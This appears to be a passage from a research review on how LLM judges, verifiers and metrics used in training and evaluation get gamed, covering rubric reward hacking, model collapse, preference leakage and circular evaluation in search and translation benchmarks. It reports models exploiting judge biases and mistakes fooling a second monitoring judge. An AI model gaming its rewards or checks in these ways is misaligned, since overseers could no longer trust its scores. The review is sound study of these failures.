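Models tended to exploit a feature sooner if it already appeared in good answers about as often as in bad ones. They took longer to exploit features that were more common in bad answers, presumably because the ordinary score discouraged those features at first. The pattern comes from six runs with one small model and artificial biases, so the timings may not apply to other systems.

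A better judge cannot fix an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that assessed responses as a whole preferred the original. The trained model gained mainly on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as completeness. A model can meet such criteria by covering every listed point, even if the answer gets worse in ways the rubric omits.

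Judge errors can add to this problem. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge scored medical answers during training, the share of newly credited rubric items that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. This share did not grow with a strong judge, but judges without a rubric still preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts.

One way to monitor this is to score the same answers with a second judge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce reward hacking, does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. This can reveal growing disagreement between the judges, but Zhou's results suggest that the second judge may be fooled too. The paper also acknowledges that the stronger judge's scores are not ground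 truth.

### Filtering a model's own training data

Developers also train models on model-written text after a verifier has removed the worst of it. Without this filter, repeated training can cause *model collapse*, in which quality and variety decline with each generation. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that selecting the data with a verifier can prevent this.

How much the filter helps depends on its error rates. If a developer had used Zhou's judge to filter the original model's answers, 28% of the accepted answers would have been correct, compared with 21% of all answers. After two rounds of training, 21% of the accepted answers and 20% of all answers would have been correct, so the filter would have become almost useless.

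Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, examined what happens over many rounds. In their mathematical model, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts data that roughly agree with it. The trained model gradually moves towards the verifier's estimate. With enough data in each round, its typical distance from that estimate after k rounds is at most

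ρᵏ × (starting distance)

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. A stricter verifier makes the model approach its estimate faster, but the end point is the same.

An invented example shows why early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round moves the model's answer halfway to 11. The table shows the model's error, which is its answer's distance from 10.

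| First estimate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 9.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Both models improve at first and then get worse. The weaker model still ends up better than it started, but the stronger one ends up worse. As with critiques of strong drafts, a verifier that helps a weak model can harm one more accurate than the verifier.

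Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small image model on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own output, filtered by a verifier. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model improved quickly and then levelled off. Its error was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, the model stopped improving early or got worse. The best verifier had far more information about real digits than the image model, and filtering passed some of that information on.

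They also trained a language model on its own news summaries, keeping the 12.5% that best matched human-written ones. Its scores rose over several rounds and then levelled off, while training without a filter brought no clear gain. This is weaker evidence about imperfect filters because this filter compared the model's summaries with human-written references. The same word-overlap formula was also used to select the data and measure the result.

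### Errors that the filter never sends back

A verifier can also control which answers get corrected. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied systems in which a cheap model answers questions and a stronger one verifies them. If the verifier rejects an answer, a teacher model replaces it, and the replacement becomes a training example. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts therefore produce no corrected examples for training.

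Suppose the cheap model gets 40% of its answers wrong and the checker accepts a quarter of those errors, or 10% of all answers. Training could eliminate the other 30%, but it has no direct way to reduce the accepted 10%. The checker would then accept every answer, even though one in ten was wrong.

In a simulation with a less accurate checker, the share of wrong answers that reached users fell from 33% to 25% when the model trained only on corrections. It fell only to 30% when the model also trained on answers the checker had accepted, because some of those were wrong. With a perfect checker, no wrong answers reached users.

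With real language models, training on the corrections made the cheap model worse. In one run, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the estimate based on the checker stayed near 3%. Rajput and colleagues attribute the decline to fine-tuning on hard examples in an unfamiliar style, which eventually broke the model's output format, so the checker's errors probably did not cause it. But the checker hid the decline, because the system's only error estimate came from it.

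The checker, GPT-4o-mini, also missed more of the larger model's mistakes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Neither model had trained against the checker, so better models may make more convincing mistakes even without reward hacking. A checker that was good enough for one generation of a model may be too weak for the next.

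### Filters that keep working

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies the quality of the filter as a critical limit when one model both writes and judges the data. Repeated judging can improve a filter. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model judges each answer several times, and the system discards any answer on which too few verdicts agree. Accuracy improved for models of several sizes. Like averaging repeated scores, repeated judging reduces noise but not bias.

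Another approach is to use the model's most common answer to each question as the label. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of these labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and still received no reward. This effect can disappear as training makes the answers more alike. In a different run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

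A few trusted labels can prevent such a collapse. In another study in their review, known answers for 20% of the problems prevented it when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

Some filters also check the reasoning. A wrong argument can reach the right answer by luck, and a filter that checks only the answer would keep it as a training example. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) rejects solutions whose intermediate values contradict one another, and reports that training then stays stable for more rounds.

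The filter need not make mistakes when a program can compute the right output. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own training problems, and a code interpreter supplied the answers. The model's accuracy on a new exam roughly doubled. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) also used an interpreter and found steady gains that did not accelerate from round to round. The original model overtook the trained one when both had many attempts at each problem. Training had made the model more likely to succeed in a few attempts but had not extended the range of problems it could solve.

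## Evaluation: the same judge used to improve and to grade

A developer can test the finished system to find out whether the refinement loop made its outputs worse. This check fails if the test uses the same evaluator that guided the loop, because agreement with the evaluator then counts as quality in the final score. Researchers call this *circular evaluation*.

In a hypothetical example, two systems, A and B, answer customers' questions. People rate A's answers 74 out of 100 on average and B's 68. A judge gives the same scores as people, except that it adds 10 points to any answer that opens with a summary. Both systems open 20% of their answers this way, so the judge overrates each by 2 points on average and still ranks A first. B's developer then revises B using the judge's feedback. B's answers improve slightly, and 90% of them now open with a summary.

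| System | People's rating | Answers with an opening summary | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 20% | 76 |
| B before revision | 68 | 20% | 70 |
| B after revision | 70 | 90% | 79 |

The judge now ranks B first, while people still rank it second. B did improve, but by 2 points, not 9. An earlier check of the judge against people would have shown perfect agreement on the ranking, because neither system had yet learned to add summaries.

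### Can a judge replace human assessors?

The fullest debate about this problem is in information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers give competing systems the same queries, and assessors mark how relevant each returned passage is. Researchers then use these marks to score and rank the systems. TREC, a long-running series of such comparisons, uses assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Human marking is expensive, so an automated judge is attractive. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source judge that reproduces a method from Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

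Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested UMBRELA on 77 entries from 19 teams at TREC 2024. On 27 queries that assessors had also marked, the ranking of entries based on UMBRELA's marks and the ranking based on the assessors' marks had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 5.5% of pairs were in opposite orders. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA's marks "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking systems.

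They also argue that human help added cost without a clear benefit. Having assessors correct UMBRELA's marks, or mark only the passages it had let through, brought the rankings no closer to the fully manual ones. UMBRELA marked passages for all 301 queries, while assessors completed about 30 queries under each procedure. Some human marks also looked wrong. For a query about cancer rates on the east coast, an assessor gave top marks to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage. UMBRELA had marked that passage as irrelevant.

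The claim covers average scores, not individual verdicts. Within single queries, tau averaged only 0.55, and the judge was more lenient than the assessors. No two people marked the same query independently, so the study could not compare this disagreement with the usual disagreement between assessors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes later work that also found close agreement on rankings despite differences over individual passages. On Brazilian Portuguese collections, though, the rankings did not agree on two measures of the top ten results.

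Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reproduced the high overall agreement but rejected the conclusion. Much of the agreement came from weak systems that any evaluator could tell apart. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, so the judge and the assessors disagreed on the order of about a quarter of pairs, although with only 27 queries some of the disagreement may be noise. A researcher who claims to have beaten the best existing system relies on comparisons among these top systems.

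Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit the judge by ranking its results with a language model's relevance judgments. The system placed 5th when scored by the judge and 28th when scored by the assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team adopted the judge. They reordered each system's results using UMBRELA's marks and scored the new results with both UMBRELA's marks and the assessors'. The results consistently improved by the assessors' marks, but tau among the top 60 systems fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means the judge ranked seven of the ten pairs in the opposite order to the assessors. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the judge's marks but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'.

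The simulation is an extreme case because the same marks were used to order and score the results, which made near-perfect scores almost inevitable. Reordering also made the systems more alike, which would make any ranking of them less stable. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. The simulation is therefore better evidence of inflated scores than of how much the rankings would worsen in practice.

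### Agreement on old systems

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) builds a general four-step argument on these results. It distinguishes a judge that evaluates systems from a judge that is a component of one, for example by reordering search results or filtering training data.

1. Researchers compare a judge with people on existing systems, few of which contain judges, and find high agreement.
2. Developers build the judge into new systems because it improves results by human standards too.
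3. The new systems drift towards outputs that the judge scores highly, so they no longer resemble the systems on which researchers checked it.
4. The judge's scores increasingly measure a system's access to the judge's own signal, and developers may adopt worse systems as a result.

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. B's developer, in the example above, only followed useful advice.

The second step has good support. Besides the simulation, Clarke's team entered a version of the organisers' baseline that a judge had reordered, and it rose from 9th to 4th place in the assessors' grading. The evidence for the last two steps comes mostly from simulations and deliberately built systems. Dietz's paper is a short position piece with no new experiments, and Dietz co-wrote several of the studies it relies on.

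Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a judge's scores. The judge must be independent of the systems it scores, and it should answer narrow questions that people can inspect. The reference material should be something a language model could not guess, and people should recheck the judge on current systems in every evaluation round. Organisers can arrange the last three, but independence depends on how the entrants built their systems.

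The two sides disagree mainly about what follows from the 2024 data, not about the data itself. Upadhyay and colleagues measured agreement on systems that mostly did not contain the judge, so a high correlation cannot show whether agreement will last once developers optimise for the judge. TREC could test that directly by having assessors mark new entries each year. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that giving the model human judgments as part of its input can make a benchmark more reliable.

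### Metric interference in translation

Translation researchers had the same problem with learned metrics before judges became common. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it *metric interference*, which occurs when researchers use the same or a related metric both to tune a system and to evaluate it.

In one experiment, a model generated 20 translations of each sentence, and the one that scored highest on a metric was selected. The table gives average scores for English to Chinese. COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics, and BLEU is a text-overlap formula.

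| Metric that chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

Selecting with either learned metric clearly raised the score on that metric and slightly lowered the score on the other. In the other three language directions, selection raised the scores on both learned metrics, which could mean that the gains were real or that the metrics shared a bias.

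Scores for individual sentences help separate these possibilities. When COMET was used to choose the translations, about a third of the sentences scored higher on COMET but lower on chrF, a formula that compares short runs of characters. Even where chrF did not change, COMET scores rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but less. A comparison with human ratings showed the same kind of distortion.

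Language-model judges behaved similarly. When Prometheus 2 chose the translations, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. The same happened with InstructScore, which gave the helpful feedback in the earlier Yoruba experiment.

Interference was milder when metrics only selected training data. Small models trained on 80,000 examples chosen by a metric usually beat a model trained on random examples, whichever metric scored them. But each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the examples that metric had chosen, so the scores could not show which metric's selection was best.

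The clearest conflict between automatic metrics and human ratings came at WMT24, an annual translation competition. Automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET to choose its outputs first in all 11 language pairs, but human ratings did not. Pombal and colleagues measured how well different metrics compared this system with its rivals. In the next table, a score of 1 would mean that a metric always agreed with people on which of two systems was better and on how confident that verdict was.

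| Evaluator | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which chose the outputs | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank, a combination of metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust, the proposed correction | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another learned metric was no better than keeping the one that had caused the interference. All the learned metrics were much less accurate against the strongest rivals, where a mistaken ranking matters most.

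*MintAdjust* estimates what COMET's score would have been without interference. It learns to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations by a system that was not tuned with any metric. It then applies the same relationship to the tuned system and reports the predicted score. The method needs no human ratings, but its inputs may share COMET's bias, and the table shows only a small gain. Other choices of input metrics and training systems raised the figure for all rivals to as much as 0.866, but that was the best of 18 combinations tested on the same data.

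### Judges that favour their students

A judge can also favour a system that never received its feedback. Developers often train a small model, called a *student*, on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model later grades the student, it may reward habits that the student copied from it.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set. The three original models then judged the students against one another on two chat benchmarks. The *leakage score* is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because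 60 is 20% more than 50.

The next table compares judges with different relationships to the models that generated the training data. The comparison uses GPT and Gemini models, and student models built on Mistral-7B.

| Relationship between the judge and the data's author | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Older series from the same family | 2.8% |

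The figure for the older series may be low because its judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, were less consistent, which would weaken any preference even if they were no fairer. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero for both kinds of student in the experiment.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students had therefore picked up detectable patterns of writing. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic differences cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Developers therefore cannot rule out leakage by hiding a student's name or asking the judge whether it recognises the text.

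The leakage score shows that two judges disagree but doesn't show which one is wrong. Li, Sun and colleagues therefore also used comparisons that people had labelled, each including an answer from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, with a difference of 17.8 percentage points.

### Reference answers refined by a model

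Even a neutral judge can give misleading scores if a model has shaped the reference answers. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* describes in unusual detail how such a test set is made. Three chat models answered 520 questions about public companies, such as how a firm's profit margin had changed. In total, 411 finance professionals supplied 3,853 critiques. They chose the best of three answers, then wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it.

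A language model then rewrote 1,257 of the answers twice, once using the written critiques and once using only the votes. With the critiques, it changed tables in 84% to 92% of answers and summaries in 74% to 81%, depending on which chat model had written the original. With only the votes, it added what it treated as best practice in 68% to 77% of answers, often including points that no expert had requested.

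A language model also summarised the critiques for use in the marking rubric. It often treated comparisons with competitors as a sign of a good answer, even when the experts had not asked for them. A rubric built this way can reward a tested model for sharing the summarising model's assumptions, though the study did not test whether the finished set favoured any model.

The evaluation of the rewritten answers had a much lower risk of circularity, because a hundred new professionals rated the original and both rewrites without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, the critique-based rewrites 7.33 and the vote-based ones 7.29. The original still had the highest rating on 18 of the 50 questions.

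Originals rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while the weakest gained up to 4. This resembles the over-editing of strong translations, but the winner's curse probably exaggerates the loss. Each question had only about ten ratings, so some originals may have reached 9 or 10 partly by chance.

The check covered only the questions that the first group of experts had agreed on most, and it measured how useful the answers seemed, not whether they were true. The study warns that rewriting can introduce false statements and recommends further checks where exact facts matter. Such an error in a reference answer would count against any tested model that got the fact right.

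### Changing the judge or the model family

A different judge helps only if it does not share the first one's bias. In the two-system example, a second judge that adds 6 points for an opening summary would still rank B first, by 75.4 to 75.2. One that adds 3 points would rank A first, by 74.6 to 72.7. In the training experiments, errors learned from one judge could also fool judges from other families.

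*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) took eight models that reorder search results, from three families, and tested them as judges. Each tended to score its own results highest, followed by those of other models in its family. Some preference for its own results is inevitable, since a model orders and scores passages by the same standard. But models in two of the families also scored each other's results well above the third family's, so switching to a judge from another family did not make the judging neutral.

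In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of switching to a different model family when evaluating 59 competing report-writing systems. A report's score was the share of reference questions it answered. Ten of the systems used Llama to write likely questions and then built their reports around them. When Llama also wrote the reference questions, those ten systems received inflated scores, and the tau between the resulting ranking and the one from human-written questions was only 0.319. When Claude wrote the reference questions, tau was 0.734. Li, Liu and colleagues expect the inflation to return if the systems also switch to Claude.

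Circularity does not explain the whole difference. With only one system per team, tau was still 0.485 for Llama's questions and 0.748 for Claude's, so Claude may have written better questions. Claude's advantage also depended on which ranking was used for comparison. Both sets of questions had a tau of 0.505 against a ranking in which people had written the questions and marked the reports, although Claude's did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems.

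### Withheld answers and human checks

Keeping the reference answers out of the loop stops a system from copying them, but the system can still guess. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a system could score between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 if it knew both the reference questions and the judge's instructions. When the researchers compared a report from such a system with an ordinary version, they could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. The scores are an upper limit because the researchers simulated perfect knowledge of the questions, but the ordinary system had already guessed some of the human-written questions on its own.

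Early results from TREC 2025 suggest how such a score can lose its value. In one track, which used an automatic judge, systems that had filtered their citations with the judge's own check all scored 0.97 to 0.99 for citation support. In another, where people graded the citations, the team's methods scored 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the gap is only suggestive. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run systems on hidden tests, which would at least stop developers from tuning to the exact questions.

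Dietz argues that developers can eventually build every automatic safeguard into their systems, including hidden labels and panels of judges, but cannot turn human judgment into a reusable component. This holds for new human ratings but less so for old ones, because developers can train a model on stored ratings and then optimise against it. Old ratings can also be unfair to new systems. In Meng and colleagues' data, assessors had never rated 15% to 24% of the top ten results from one recent model, and the scoring treated unrated passages as irrelevant.

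A human spot check also has to be large enough to detect the difference between A and B. Suppose the gap between people's ratings of A's and B's answers to the same question has a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten questions, the average gap has a standard error of 4.7 points, which is larger than the true difference of 4 points. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 110 questions.

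People who check a judge should not see its marks first. In the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, the average per-query tau between UMBRELA and the assessors was 0.55 when the assessors worked independently and 0.72 when they edited UMBRELA's marks. The two procedures used different queries, but anchoring on the judge's marks would produce such a rise.

Human labels can also correct a judge instead of replacing it. Li, Sun and colleagues used a separate set of labelled comparisons to adjust GPT-4's verdicts, which cut its bias towards its students from 17.8 points to 7.3. Instructions to the judge and paraphrased answers did not reduce the bias. This kind of correction depends on which systems are in the labelled set, so a developer would need new labels whenever the systems under test change.
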